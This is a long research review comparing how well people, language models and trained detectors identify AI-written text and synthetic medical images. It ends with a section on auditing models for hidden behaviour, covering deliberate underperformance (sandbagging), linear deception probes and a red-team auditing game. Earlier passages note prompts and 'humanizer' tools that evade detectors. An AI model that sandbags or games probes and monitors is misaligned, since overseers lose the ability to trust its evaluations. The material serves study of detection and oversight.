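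The kind of text also mattered. In a pilot with stories from Reddit, the four weak readers caught 62.5% of the AI stories, somewhat more than they managed with articles. The researchers put this down to superficial differences, such as capital letters and abbreviations that the model had not been asked to imitate. (The study's table gives even its best reader a 93.3% false-positive rate on these stories. The column probably shows the share of human stories correctly cleared.)

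### Newer models

Russell and colleagues published the study in July 2025, but the models in it date from 2024. No known study has repeated the experiment with models from 2026, and Reader 3's results show why one is needed. The closest support is *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), in which 19 annotators averaged 87.6% accuracy across 16 datasets in nine languages, close to the panel's individual average of 91%. Two raters in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) also did well at spotting AI-written survey answers, probably because the respondents had made little effort to hide their use of AI.

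The weak results for prompted language models in 2025 are out of date. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models a single prompt, with no guide and no examples. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o was 55% accurate at telling who had written the prose, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 94% accurate. The best models matched Pangram 4.1 on the kinds of text where the researchers could compare them. The team, which includes Russell, Karpinska, Iyyer and Pangram's Bradley Emi, did not test human readers this time.

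Pangram 4.1 is also much cheaper than the panel. At the rates Desai and colleagues quote, checking a 751-word document, the average length in their collection, costs about 38 cents with Pangram and $14 with the panel. However, The Decoder reports that three commercial detectors, which missed at most 0.7% of plain AI text in a test by Epoch AI, did worse when the models imitated a particular author.

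Much current writing also doesn't fit the study's two labels. The researchers treated every article as wholly human or wholly AI, though they acknowledge that some of the published articles may contain AI edits. For *IdeaLens*, 17 computer science students and faculty members wrote 50 stories in their own words from AI-generated outlines. Pangram 4 flagged 8% of these stories, while a classifier trained to judge the ideas flagged 68%. Russell's readers often cited a lack of originality, so they might have suspected some of these stories, but Russell's study included no such texts.

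## Why other studies of AI-written text find weaker readers

The five readers on that panel are unusual. In most studies, people recognise AI-written text only slightly more often than they would by guessing. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) had 214 people judge 500 texts, half of them written by language models, across ten genres. After the researchers removed low-quality responses, 7,943 judgments remained, about 37 per person, and roughly 59% were correct. Two automated detectors were 88% accurate on the same texts.

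Practice hardly helped, with a learning effect of only 0.1% to 0.2%. Readers could tick reasons for their verdict, such as monotony or a lack of cohesion, but doing so had very little effect on their accuracy. They did better on factual texts and texts with a fixed structure than on more complex genres, and their accuracy varied with the model that wrote the text.

### Readers who agree with each other and are wrong

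*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or a language model had written short self-descriptions for professional, hospitality or dating profiles. They could not tell the difference, with accuracy near 50%, but they were not guessing at random, because they tended to agree about which profiles seemed human.

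Readers agreed with each other because they relied on the same cues. They took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although these cues did not separate the human profiles from the AI ones. In the lens model, these readers are fairly consistent (R_s is well above zero) but know almost nothing about which cues are valid (G is close to zero).

An invented example shows why this is worse than guessing. Suppose 40% of human profiles and 40% of AI profiles contain a contraction. Readers call 70% of the profiles with a contraction human, and 45% of those without one. They therefore call 55% of the profiles from each source human, so they are right half the time. If a model puts a contraction in every profile it writes, readers call 70% of the AI profiles human but still call 55% of the human profiles human, and their accuracy falls to 42.5%.

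Jakesch and colleagues similarly tuned AI profiles to the cues readers actually used, and readers judged those profiles human more often than profiles written by people. A majority vote would not have corrected these errors as it did for Russell's panel, because the readers all relied on the same cues.

### Chat messages with too much slang

Language models can make the same mistake when they act as judges. Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *PersonaFactory*, had models rewrite short messages to chatbots in the voices of invented people, using a description of how each person types. They then showed three language models 182 real English messages, each next to its rewrite, and asked which read more like something a real person had typed. All three preferred the rewrites. One of them chose the rewrite for 67.6% of the messages and the real message for 17.6%, and its choice for the rest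 changed with the order of the two texts. The rewrites contained greetings, slang and emoji several times as often as real messages do.

In a separate test, AI specialists judged rewrites and real messages one at a time, in languages they knew well. They were right in 55.3% of 85 judgments (confidence interval 44.7% to 65.4%), so they may have been guessing. They labeled 59% of the rewrites and 71% of the real messages as human. The question was also slightly unclear, because answering "yes" meant calling a text authentic and readable as well as human. Doan and colleagues call the study preliminary, and most languages had only one rater.

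Four language models judged the same texts and were 50.5% to 57.4% accurate, far below the 94% that Desai and colleagues report for the best model on longer documents. They called 83% to 89% of the rewrites human, a higher share than the specialists did. The gap with Desai and colleagues could be due to the shorter messages or the weaker models, the best known of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the study doesn't show which.

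A classifier trained on labelled examples did much better. It was 84.6% accurate at distinguishing real messages from rewrites of the same messages, and a simpler one that used only stylistic features reached 68.2%. On plain paraphrases with no invented person behind them, the trained classifier's accuracy was only 75.9%. Adding a personality therefore seems to have left more for it to detect. Too much slang fools a judge who thinks that slang is human, but a classifier fitted to ground truth can learn that too much of it is a sign of a machine. (The classifier and the specialists did not judge the same set of texts, so the gap between them is only approximate.)

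### Linguists, teachers and translators

People who work with language professionally have not done much better than the general public. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, describe a 2023 study by Casal and Kessler in which applied linguists tried unsuccessfully to tell whether a person or an AI had written each of several research abstracts. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Do teachers spot AI?*, gave 89 trainee teachers and 200 experienced ones a mix of ChatGPT and student essays. Neither group could reliably pick out the AI essays, and both were overconfident.

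Farrell (2026), in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, asked 69 translators to rate how likely it was that an AI had written each of three Italian short stories. ChatGPT had written two of them and a human author had written the third. The ratings were inconclusive on average, but 16.2% of the translators distinguished the AI stories from the human one, a subset Farrell reports as statistically significant.

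Three stories is a very small sample, and so are the abstracts from four studies that the linguists read. One odd human story or unusually good AI story could decide the result. But people from three professions with close knowledge of written language did poorly in three separate studies, so being writers, editors and teachers is unlikely to be the only reason Russell's readers succeeded.

### Native speakers who study AI text

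The best results outside Russell's study come from *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, the multilingual study with an average accuracy of 87.6%. Its 19 annotators ranged from fourth-year undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. All were native speakers of the language they judged, had training in language technology and had worked with AI-written text. The study was designed to find the upper limit of human ability, so it included no lay readers.

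The average covers results from chance to perfection.

| Texts | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English peer reviews | Pick the human text from a pair | 99.8% |
| Chinese answers to online questions | Pick from a pair | 98.0% to 100% |
| Chinese student essays | Pick from a pair | 98.0% |
| News in six languages | Pick from a pair | 80.3% to 100% |
| Arabic summaries | Pick from a pair | 82.0% |
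| Russian academic summaries | Judge a single text | 80.0% |
| Kazakh Wikipedia | Pick from a pair | 79.7% |
| Vietnamese Wikipedia | Pick from a pair | 50.7% |
| Arabic tweets | Judge a single text | 50.1% |

The peer reviews were the only English texts, and one student judged all 400 examples. That near-perfect score offers little reassurance after the ICLR affair, because a conference organiser never gets a human review of the same paper to compare with each suspect one.

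Picking the human text from a pair is easier than judging one text alone, even though guessing gives 50% in both tasks. The reader only has to decide which text looks more human, and needs no cutoff. Accuracy on pairs is in effect an AUC. If readers' impressions of the two kinds of text follow bell curves like those assumed for cues to lying, then

accuracy on pairs = Φ(d/√2)

accuracy on single texts = Φ(d/2)

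An accuracy of 87.6% on pairs implies d = 1.63, which corresponds to 79% on single texts. The conversion is rough because a few tasks did not use pairs and the average mixes very easy texts with very hard ones. But it suggests that these annotators trailed Russell's readers, who averaged 91% on single articles, by more than the raw figures show.

Some of the cues may also have come from how the researchers collected the texts. AI texts often had bullet points and formatting symbols, while human texts tended to be plain blocks, possibly because copying them into a dataset had removed their formatting. The differences in content were more interesting. Human writers gave specific names, dates and places, drew on local culture and religion, and varied more in length and mood.

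The annotators then wrote new prompts telling the models to avoid these giveaways. When they repeated the test on 13 of the datasets, their average accuracy fell to 72.5%. By the conversion above, that is about 66% on single texts, not far above the 59% in Kalashnikova and colleagues' study. A better prompt and a harder task therefore remove most of the advantage that trained specialists have over ordinary readers.

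### What explains the gap

The studies differ in so many ways at once that nobody can attribute the gap to a single cause.

| Study | Readers | Texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Five frequent users, four of them chosen by screening tests | Single articles | 91% |
| *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* | 19 native speakers trained in language technology | Mostly pairs, 16 datasets | 87.6% |
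| The same, with better prompts | The same annotators | Mostly pairs, 13 datasets | 72.5% |
| Kalashnikova and colleagues | 214 people | Ten genres | 59% |
| Doan and colleagues | Ten AI specialists | Single chat messages | 55% |
| Jakesch and colleagues | 4,600 people | Short self-descriptions | About chance |

Differences in the texts are the best-supported explanation, because several studies compare the same readers on different material. Changing the prompts caused most of the drop from 87.6% to 72.5%. The model also matters, but more capable models aren't always harder to detect. One Italian annotator picked the human news story 88% of the time when the alternative came from a small Italian model, and 100% of the time when it came from GPT-4o. For Arabic tweets, however, GPT-4o was harder to detect than a smaller model.

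Genre also has a large effect. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* lists an earlier experiment by Chein and colleagues in which 203 online participants correctly judged 57% of news texts and 78% of social media comments, with the same model writing all the AI versions. These results count against length as the main explanation, because comments are usually shorter than news. Very short texts contain fewer cues, which probably contributed to the poor results on tweets and chat messages, but none of these studies varied length alone.

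So far, the effect of pairing has mostly been calculated rather than measured. The conversion above predicts a difference of about eight percentage points between accuracy on paired and single texts at the multilingual study's average. But the study used single texts only for tweets and Russian summaries, so comparing the two formats also reflects differences in genre and language. Accuracy was almost the same on Arabic summaries judged in pairs (82%) and Russian summaries judged singly (80%).

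*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports that training with explicit feedback teaches people to distinguish AI-written text from human writing by correcting their misconceptions about how AI writes and how readable its text is. The training also makes people better at judging their own ability. Russell's panel succeeded without feedback during the study, but people who use a chatbot every day may have had an informal version of this training, since they know that a machine wrote every answer they read.

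Familiarity with AI output seems to matter a lot, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about texts. Russell's strong and weak readers differed widely in accuracy on the same articles, which is hard to explain except by differences between the readers. But there were only nine readers, and four of the five strong ones had passed a screening test. The multilingual study has no lay readers to compare with its specialists. Doan and colleagues' raters specialized in AI but did poorly at judging short messages. A convincing test would randomly assign some people to use language models for several months and others not to, then compare how well the two groups detect AI text.

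### Error rates of commercial detectors

The accuracy of detectors also varies with the material, although the best ones start from a much higher level. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on 1,992 passages from six genres, including news, novels and restaurant reviews. One open-source detector flagged up to 78% of human text as AI-generated, so the warning that AI detectors are unreliable is correct for some of them.

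According to the University of Chicago Booth School of Business, the three commercial detectors in the study all had false-positive rates below 1%. Pangram missed between 2% and 4% of AI texts, GPTZero between roughly 0% and 2%, and Originality.ai between 10% and 40%, depending on the model. The Decoder reports lower miss rates for Pangram, with almost no misses on medium and long passages and usually less than 1% on short ones. The two accounts may refer to different versions of the working paper or to different thresholds. Both put Pangram's false-positive rate close to zero.

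Those AI texts came from 2025 models. Jabarian and Imas also ran AI texts through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" program that rewrites them to evade detectors, and Pangram still performed well. Epoch AI tested newer models in 2026 and tried to disguise their text differently, by asking them to imitate particular authors. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established writers, all published before ChatGPT's release. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages by an author and wrote a new piece in that author's style. Each model then wrote a second piece on the same topic from a basic prompt, without the examples.

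| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plain AI passages missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Imitations missed, all genres | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitations missed, fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations missed, blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations missed, scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Scientific writing was the hardest genre for all three detectors. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author. This may be because scientific prose follows strict conventions, which leave fewer stylistic differences between human and model writing.

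Pangram and GPTZero can label a text as a mixture of human and AI writing. Epoch AI counted this "mixed" label as a miss because a model had written the whole passage. If it counts as a detection instead, Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations falls from 10.1% to 6.1%, and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%.

Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 0.6%, or somewhat more because each author contributed five passages. The test included no human readers, so nobody knows whether Russell's panel would have caught the scientific imitations that the detectors missed.

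### Which cues carry over

A reader who relies on words that one model uses often can fail on text from another model, and simple classifiers can fail in the same way. In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that uses a weighted sum of 284 measurable features. The training texts came from 30 models and ten domains, such as news, stories and scientific writing. The features included parts of speech, emotional words, readability and lexical richness (how varied the vocabulary is).

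Balanced accuracy was 83.8% when the test texts came from the same domains and models as the training texts, and 81.2% on new domains and two new models, GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Longformer, a neural network and the more powerful classifier, fell from 90.9% to 71.7%, apparently because it had learned more that was specific to its training data.

A harder test left out one combination of domain and model family at a time. The weighted sum still usually ranked AI texts above human ones, with an AUC of 0.951 compared with 0.969 on familiar material. But its macro F1, which depends on the verdicts and the mix of texts, fell from 0.83 to 0.60. The researchers attribute drops like this to scores that shift relative to the cutoff. Such a detector needs a new cutoff more than new cues, but setting one requires labelled texts of the new kind.

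Lexical richness was by far the most useful group of features. Only three of the 284 features measured it, but removing them cut the macro F1 on new domains and models from 0.81 to 0.58. The classifier scored 0.89 with those three alone, so adding the other 281 made it worse on unfamiliar material. Similarly, people judging alibis did worse when they used other cues besides the amount of detail.

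Even this cue may not stay reliable. Kendro and colleagues note that older ChatGPT models often had a less varied vocabulary than people, while newer ones often have a more varied one. A classifier that treats low variety as a sign of AI would then apply its best cue in the wrong direction. In their comparison of 120 ChatGPT essays with 240 human ones, the AI essays were more varied on every measure, and two newer models, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, differed most from the human writers.

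### False accusations of non-native writers

The best-known complaint about detectors also concerns vocabulary. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they seldom flagged essays by American eighth-graders.

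Many early detectors flagged a text if a language model could easily predict its words. People writing in a second language may use common words and familiar phrases, which are predictable whoever writes them. Liang and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays. After this AI editing, the false-positive rate fell to about 12%.

A later study suggests that the bias is avoidable. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, built detectors from linguistic features and word predictability, using essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. These detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. But they were trained on the same kind of essay they were tested on, an advantage that general-purpose detectors usually lack.

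Kendro and colleagues found similar evidence in essays by 240 people, half of them native English speakers, who all answered a TOEFL question. Lexical diversity did not differ significantly between groups with different language backgrounds and levels of education. Every group differed from every ChatGPT model on five of the six measures, and the exception was a measure based on words with similar meanings. A detector that uses vocabulary well should therefore be able to tell non-native writers from ChatGPT. But each group had only 30 writers, and the least educated had finished high school, so the result may not hold for beginners.

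Neither finding shows that the commercial detectors of 2026 avoid falsely flagging language students' essays. Epoch AI's human passages came from well-known bloggers, published fiction writers and scientists, whose prose may be very unlike a language student's essay. A school that wants to use a detector on such essays could first test it on work its students handed in before ChatGPT was released, since any flag on that work would almost certainly be wrong.

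## Doctors and biologists looking at synthetic medical images

With medical images, researchers can compare people who have seen thousands of real examples with people who have seen none. They can't do this with AI-written text, because almost everyone reads prose every day. The comparison tests the effect of domain expertise, which needn't include familiarity with AI-generated images.

### Kidney tissue judged by students

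In *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024) showed each of 816 students at German universities 16 images of mouse kidney tissue. Eight were genuine, and eight came from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the researchers had adapted to kidney tissue using either three or 15 genuine images. The students knew that some images were artificial. 290 of them had never seen a histological image (stained tissue under a microscope), and 526 had seen many during biomedical training.

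The newcomers judged 54.5% of the images correctly and the experienced students 69.3%. Both groups did about equally well on genuine and artificial images, so neither favoured one verdict. The table shows each group's accuracy on each kind of image, with the last two columns calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| | Genuine | Made from 3 pictures | Made from 15 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No histology experience | 54% | 62% | 49% |
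| Histology experience | 69% | 76% | 63% |

The experienced group scored 13 to 16 percentage points higher than the inexperienced group on every kind of image. But both groups scored 12 to 14 points lower on fakes made from 15 training pictures than on fakes made from three, a drop almost as large as the benefit of experience. Hartung and colleagues point out that a real forger could collect far more training pictures, generate hundreds of fakes and submit the most convincing one.

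Ten of the experienced students got all 16 images right. If everyone in that group had a 69.3% chance of getting each image right, only one or two would have managed it, so some of these students were probably much better than average.

The study calls the experienced students "experts", but they were mostly undergraduates, with an average age of 23. It shows that some training in histology is better than none, but not how much years of professional experience would help. Hartung and colleagues expect that an experienced pathologist would do better.

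### Four radiologists and 1,600 chest X-rays

*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested board-certified radiologists with 20, 16, 13 and 4 years of experience. The study started with 320 real chest X-rays that showed pneumonia, an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung or fluid around the lung. Two general-purpose image models, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview, each made two imitations of every X-ray. For the first, the model received only a text prompt with the patient's age, sex and radiology findings. For the second, it also received a normal X-ray from someone of the same sex and similar age, and added the disease to it.

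The radiologists saw all 1,600 X-rays one at a time. Overall, they caught 45.0% of the synthetic X-rays and mistook 7.6% of the real ones for synthetic. The next table gives their detection rates for the synthetic X-rays.

| | Text prompt only | Text prompt and a real X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-2 | 48.7% | 30.2% |
| gemini-3-pro-image-preview | 63.5% | 37.8% |
| Both models | 56.1% | 34.0% |

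Wang and colleagues think the real X-ray helps because it supplies believable anatomy, grey tones and noise, which a model working from text has to generate. Fake X-rays of collapsed lungs were the easiest to detect (55.2%), perhaps because the models render the fine line at the lung's edge poorly.

The low false-positive rate means the radiologists had a high threshold for calling an X-ray synthetic. Nobody had told them that four in five of the images were synthetic, and they flagged only 37.5% of all the images. Of those they flagged, 96% were synthetic, but so were 70% of the images they accepted as real.

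A rough calculation can separate this caution from their ability to tell the images apart. If their impressions of real and synthetic X-rays follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves is

d = Φ⁻¹(0.924) + Φ⁻¹(0.450) = 1.43 − 0.13 = 1.31

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. With a threshold halfway between the curves, they would have judged Φ(1.31/2) = 74% of each kind correctly. They would have caught many more fakes, but they would also have flagged 26% of the real X-rays.

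Radiologists rarely see fake X-rays at work, so their caution about calling one fake is reasonable, just as truth bias is reasonable where lies are rare. If 1% of X-rays were synthetic, about 94% of the X-rays that radiologists flagged would be real, even with a false-positive rate of 7.6%.

### Pairs and votes

Each radiologist then looked again at the fakes they had missed among those based on real X-rays. This time each fake appeared next to a real X-ray of the same disease, and the radiologist had to say which was which. They were right in 82% of these pairs. The table shows each radiologist's results for this kind of fake, calculated from the study's counts.

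| Years of experience | Caught when shown alone | Correct in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43% | 98% |
| 16 | 30% | 92% |
| 13 | 51% | 71% |
| 4 | 12% | 69% |

Choosing between two images, like choosing between two texts, requires no threshold for calling one fake, so the two columns are not directly comparable. The least experienced radiologist caught only 12% of the fakes when judging images one at a time but did clearly better than chance on pairs, which suggests that the low detection rate was partly due to reluctance to flag anything.

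Accuracy at telling a fake X-ray from a matching real one rose with experience, but four readers are too few to establish a trend. The pairs also differed between readers. The radiologist with 13 years of experience had already caught half of these fakes, so the remaining ones may have been harder. An insurer would have no matching real X-ray for comparison.

The radiologists often disagreed about which X-rays were fake. Fleiss' kappa was 0.31 for the fakes made from text and 0.13 for those based on a real X-ray. A majority vote would work less well here than it did for Russell's readers, who were each usually right, because most of these radiologists missed more than half of the fakes based on real X-rays. If the four judged independently, a majority of at least three would flag only about 10% of those fakes.

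Again assuming independence, a rule that flags an X-ray when any one of the four is suspicious would catch about 83% of the synthetic X-rays, but it would also flag about 27% of the real ones. Voting did help in *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), where radiologists judging real and synthetic X-rays were right about 80% of the time individually and 96.7% of the time by vote.

### Years of practice and the effect of a warning

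Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine in New York and his colleagues tested 17 radiologists from six countries, with between 0 and 40 years of experience. Years of experience did not correlate with accuracy, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, which published the study. With only 17 people, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit from experience.

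Radiologists who specialised in bones and muscles did better than the others, so knowing a particular part of the body well may matter more than years of experience. In *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts*, five orthopaedic surgeons also did better than ten radiologists at telling real knee X-rays from synthetic ones (65.3% compared with 59.4%), but the difference was small and so were the groups.

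At first, the 17 radiologists in Tordjman's study did not know its purpose. They gave diagnoses and rated image quality for 154 X-rays, half of them made by GPT-4o. Seven remarked that some were AI-generated, according to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. After the researchers told them about the fakes, the radiologists correctly classified 75% of the GPT-4o set and 70% of a second set, with chest X-rays from a specialised generator called RoentGen.

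The 41% is a share of radiologists and the 75% is a share of images, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the warning improved accuracy, though the results are sometimes presented as a rise from one to the other. Ten of the 17 radiologists looked through 77 fakes without mentioning anything artificial. The fakes also looked medically convincing. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that diagnostic accuracy was about 92% for both real and synthetic images.

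According to JUCM, radiologists who were already familiar with AI did no better. This differs from the findings on AI-written text, but someone can know a lot about AI without having seen many synthetic X-rays. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, nine cardiologists did no better than chance on heart scans made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), a type of program they had never heard of. Their accuracy later rose by about 20%, so practice with such images may help.

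### A synthetic patient with vitiligo

In one study, experienced dermatologists were worse than residents (doctors still in training) at spotting an AI-generated photograph. Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *When expertise fails*, showed 31 dermatologists four photographs of people with vitiligo, a disease in which patches of skin lose their colour. One of the photographs was made by ChatGPT-5. Eight of the nine residents identified it, compared with eight of the 22 experienced dermatologists. The experienced group included three leading vitiligo specialists, who all thought it was real.

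The accuracy figures imply that the residents also wrongly flagged real photographs as synthetic in 12 of 27 cases (44%). The experienced dermatologists did so in 40 of 66 (61%). They were evidently willing to call a photograph synthetic, but they did so more often for real photographs than for the synthetic one.

The synthetic face had medical errors that a specialist could recognise, such as eyebrows and a beard that stayed dark where the skin had lost its colour. Vitiligo usually turns such hair white. Once they knew the photograph was synthetic, all three leading specialists but none of the residents pointed this out. The residents mentioned the photograph's texture or said that it looked off. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that the specialists recognised the disease quickly and didn't check whether the details made sense, but the study did not measure how anyone reached a verdict.

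The study used only one synthetic image, so it can't show whether experience generally makes dermatologists worse at this task. The 88.9% and 36.4% are the shares of two groups who recognised that image as fake, and an image with different flaws could easily reverse the order. Testing more dermatologists would only make the result for this image more precise. The difference is also statistically fragile. If one more resident had missed the fake, the p-value would have risen from 0.015 to about 0.054.

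The groups differed in age as well as experience, and younger doctors may be more used to looking at digital images. The three real photographs came from a stock-photo site, a news article and a patient-information page, and the researchers did not match their lighting or resolution to the synthetic image. A resident who judged by texture could have been reacting to differences in source, lighting or resolution.

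### Doctors and trained detectors on the same images

Neither Hartung and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues ran a classifier on their images. Tordjman's team tested four general-purpose language models that had not been trained for the task. On a mix of real X-rays and fakes made by GPT-4o, GPT-4o itself was 85% accurate, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. Radiologists averaged 75%. In its own press release, AI or Not (2026), a company that sells a detector, claims 95% accuracy on the study's public images.

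In *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested a trained detector and doctors on the same images. They collected 116,000 real and synthetic images, using 12 generators for the synthetic ones. Their detector starts from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and adds layers for detecting small irregularities in texture and pixel noise. The test used 50 real and 50 synthetic images for each of six kinds of medical image.

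| Images | Specialist | Specialist's accuracy | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, MRI, CT and X-ray | Radiologist | 72.3% | 89.8% |
| Tissue slides | Pathologist | 74.1% | 95.8% |
| Endoscopy | Gastroenterologist | 68.5% | 92.0% |

The detector's lead of 18 to 24 percentage points is large, but the study tested only one specialist in each field. The detector had also trained on thousands of labelled images from the same generators, whereas the study mentions no practice examples for the specialists. Some of the percentages are impossible for 100 yes-or-no verdicts, so they may be averages of repeated readings.

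The images were only 256 × 256 pixels, which probably made the specialists less accurate. In *Overcoming barriers to data sharing with medical image generation*, radiologists could not tell real chest X-rays from synthetic ones at 128 × 128 pixels but were 71% accurate at 512 × 512. Doctors at hospital workstations see far more detail than even 512 × 512 pixels can show.

Other trained detectors were generally no better than the doctors. Li, Xing and colleagues trained seven existing detectors on the same images, which averaged between 60.5% and 71.8% on the full test set. The radiologist scored 72.3%, higher than each of the seven averaged on the same four kinds of scan. The pathologist and the gastroenterologist each beat four of them. These comparisons are approximate because the doctors saw only a sample of the images. The new detector's lead over the other seven may be somewhat inflated,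 because researchers have a reason to work harder on their own detector than on its rivals.

Detectors can also be trained using doctors' knowledge. For *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) had medical experts write guidelines for inspecting scans in which an image editor had added or removed signs of disease. One guideline is to distrust a lesion that lacks the expected side effects, such as surrounding swelling. The detector learned from explanations based on these guidelines, labelled images and the exact locations of the edits. Chen and colleagues report a 7.65% improvement in accuracy over strong existing methods, but it is unclear how much of that gain came from the guidelines.

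### Fakes from an unfamiliar generator

A detector trained on today's generators will eventually have to classify images from new ones. Li, Xing and colleagues tested their detector on retinal images from a generator it had not seen in training. It was 86.6% accurate, compared with an average of 91.6% for the generators it had seen. That is still higher than the three specialists' scores, though no specialist judged the retinal images.

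In *CTForensics*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on CT images from a single generator, then tested them on images from that generator and nine others. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, was 99.98% accurate on the familiar generator but only 50% to 52% accurate on six of the nine new ones, where guessing gives 50%. The team's own detector averaged 96% across all ten, with a low of 81%. No doctors took part, so the study doesn't show whether they would have been more accurate than ResNet-50.

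Some of the failures happened only because the threshold for calling an image fake was badly set. A detector called NPR was exactly 50% accurate on images from one new generator, GenerateCT, but its average precision was 93.4%. Average precision, like AUC, measures how well a detector ranks fake images above real ones, and guessing gives about 50% here. A new threshold would therefore have fixed most of NPR's mistakes.

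A new cutoff could not have fixed ResNet-50's performance on scans in which Stable Diffusion had added or removed tumours. Its average precision on these was 33.5%, close to the worst possible value of about 31%. It must have scored most of the altered scans as more genuine than the real ones, so the cues it had learned were misleading. Russell's Reader 3 had the same problem when a new language model wrote informally.

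Detectors for ordinary photographs also often fail on images from new generators. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) found that many were less than 55% accurate on images from generators they had not trained on. The best, SAFE, reached 93.9%. But SAFE averaged 64% on the medical scans in *CTForensics*, so a detector that works on photographs from new generators may still fail on medical scans.

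Even the 96% average may not hold in a hospital. All the real scans in *CTForensics* came from one public collection, while the fakes came from many sources. A detector could score well by learning to recognise that collection, just as the hotel-review classifiers may have learned to recognise paid writers. It might then flag genuine scans from another hospital's machines as fake, and the test included no such scans to check this.

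## Auditors searching for a model's hidden behaviour

The judges of essays, stories and X-rays assessed one output at a time, but an auditor has to assess the model that produced the outputs. The model might pursue a goal that its developers never intended, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. The auditor uses the model's answers as cues, and can choose the questions and collect as many answers as time allows. Some auditors can also measure what happens inside the model.

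Nobody can be sure which released models have hidden behaviours, so researchers plant one themselves in order to know the right answer. In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what the first team did.

### How a linear probe works

A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations at one layer, much as the hotel-review classifiers were weighted sums of word counts. The steps below follow *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), except for the third, which is necessary only when the probe is used to reach verdicts.

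1. Record activations on honest and dishonest answers. The researcher tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, supplies the beginning of a factual statement as its answer, and saves the activations for each token. Then the researcher does the same with an instruction to pretend to be deceptive.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from the activations which of the two instructions the model received.
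3. Set a threshold on ordinary text. The researcher scores everyday conversations in which the model has no evident reason to lie, and picks, say, the score that only 1% of them exceed.
4. Score new answers. The researcher averages the activations over the tokens of each answer, applies the weights, and flags the answer if its score is above the threshold.

The supplied answer has the same words under both instructions, and Natarajan and colleagues leave out its last five tokens so that the statement ends before it becomes true or false. The probe therefore has to use whatever the instruction changed inside the model, and can't succeed by recognising false sentences.

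An invented example with only two activations shows the arithmetic. Honest answers average 1 on the first activation and 3 on the second, and dishonest ones average 3 and 2. The simplest kind of probe uses the differences between these averages, 2 and −1, as its weights:

score = 2 × (first activation) − 1 × (second activation)

The average honest answer scores −1 and the average dishonest one scores 4. If 99% of ordinary answers score below 2.5, the threshold is 2.5. A new answer with activations of 2.5 and 2 scores 3, so the probe flags it. Logistic regression sets the weights differently but uses them in the same way.

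The method assumes that a real lie changes the activations the same way the instruction to pretend did. It is meant to detect only lies, so it may classify a mistaken model as honest.

### Five models and 240 hours

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report a game that tested whether a team of specialists could identify models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, of which two were sandbaggers and three were harmless. The red team could restore the sandbaggers' full ability, and a model counted as sandbagging only if this raised its score by at least ten percentage points on at least one test.

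A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts, use probes, and compare each model with a small model they knew was harmless. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, they had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagger and 50% or less for each harmless model, and support their accusations with clear evidence.

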